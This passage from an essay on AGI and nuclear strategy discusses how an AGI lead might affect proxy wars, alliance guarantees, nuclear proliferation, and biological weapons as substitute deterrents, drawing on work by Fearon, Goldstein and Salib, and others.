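In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) object to the idea that superiority brings concessions. They say that its supporters confuse deterring an attack with forcing a rival to make concessions, and that President Kennedy learned during the Cuban missile crisis how little superiority was worth. But the Soviet Union could still have destroyed some American cities in 1962. No country has ever lost a working nuclear arsenal to an enemy's attack, so none of these studies can show directly what would happen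 if one did.

### Proxy wars

If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the leading country may fight more proxy wars, as Goldstein and Salib expect. In these wars, nuclear powers support opposing sides in another country but generally neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. The risk of nuclear war might therefore rise only a little.

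This resembles what political scientists call the stability–instability paradox. If both sides know that a major war would be suicidal, they may feel safer starting small ones. Rauchhaus found support for the idea, but Bell and Miller found little once they accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before it had nuclear weapons. Goldsmith compared how much India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States fought with estimates of how much each pair would have fought without nuclear weapons, and also found limited support.

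These studies may have missed the wars that matter most here. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflict. When they included it, pairs of nuclear powers were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. That fits Goldstein and Salib's prediction, but nuclear powers also tend to have the money and foreign interests to support other people's wars.

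Fearon is less sure that AGI would favour attackers. Azerbaijan used drones to take territory in Nagorno-Karabakh, but Ukraine has used them to stop Russian advances. Attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them, so he guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it. Before then, a state that was ahead in AGI could still win easily, especially if it disabled its enemy's communications.

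*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) presents a model in which a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because governments fear that even a small clash could turn nuclear. By this reasoning, there could be fewer small wars while a rival's second strike was becoming unreliable, but each would be much more dangerous.

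Once the weaker country lost its second strike, the leading country would no longer need proxies to avoid nuclear retaliation. The weaker country might need them more. It could secretly arm rebels against the leader's allies and deny responsibility, but if it were caught, the leader could now punish it directly.

### Allies and new nuclear states

Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on a nuclear ally. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If China could disarm the United States, these allies could hardly rely on that promise. Japan and South Korea might then seek terms with China or try to build nuclear weapons of their own.

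If the United States had the advantage, its promise to defend its allies could become more believable. During the Cold War, the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. An American government that could disarm its enemy would not have to take that risk. Its allies might feel safer from other countries, but they would also depend more on American goodwill, since no rival power could offer them an alternative.

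South Korea is an obvious candidate to build its own bomb. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 per cent of South Koreans supported the idea. The Modern War Institute considers a scenario in which South Korea, which already has plans to strike North Korean launchers, acquires far better AI for finding them. South Korea might then be able to threaten the North's arsenal without its ally the United States, which would make Kim Jong Un more nervous whatever the American government intended.

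AGI could also make nuclear weapons easier to build. Fearon thinks it might begin to spread the necessary knowledge to more governments and even to private groups. But a government has less reason to build a small arsenal if a state that led in AGI could destroy it on the first day of a war. The weapons might still be useful against a neighbour without that ability. Pakistan cares more about what India can do than what the United States can.

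A new nuclear power would be most vulnerable while it was building its first weapons. A leading state that had just disarmed its main rivals would hardly want new ones to emerge, and it could attack their weapons factories at little risk to itself. Its efforts to prevent proliferation could therefore often cause wars, much as Monteiro would expect.

### Substitutes for a nuclear deterrent

A country that lost its nuclear weapons could still have other ways to retaliate. Fearon notes that Seoul is so close to the border that North Korea could do terrible damage to it with conventional missiles. South Korea would therefore have much to lose from a war even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons. Most countries are not so close to an enemy's capital, so they might look for other ways to threaten a distant population.

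Biological weapons would be one possibility. A laboratory is much harder to recognise from a satellite than a missile silo, and an attacker would not need a missile to spread a disease. According to Pruet and colleagues, a major uncertainty is how far AI will reduce the resources needed for biological attacks. Fearon worries somewhat less about governments using such weapons than about terrorists or laboratory accidents, because governments have to consider retaliation, treaties and the risk of infecting their own people. A government that already expected to be destroyed might care less about these.

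A biological weapon, however, has serious defects as a deterrent. The enemy has to know about it, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons, so announcing one would invite sanctions or an attack. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret programme, which could not deter anyone who did not know about it. Such weapons can also kill people by accident, as in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66.

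The country leading in AGI might also develop vaccines and treatments fastest. An infectious disease would then do the most harm to poorer countries, and perhaps to the people of the country that released it. Goldstein and Salib mention weapons that target people with particular genes, which could in theory avoid this problem. Fearon suspects that human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would make such weapons hard to build, but he does not rule them out.

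A biological deterrent would also create a new kind of false alarm. Radar can show where a missile came from, but scientists may need months to establish where a disease began, and sometimes they never agree. If a natural epidemic broke out in the leading country soon after it had threatened a disarmed rival, its government might mistake the epidemic for an attack and retaliate.
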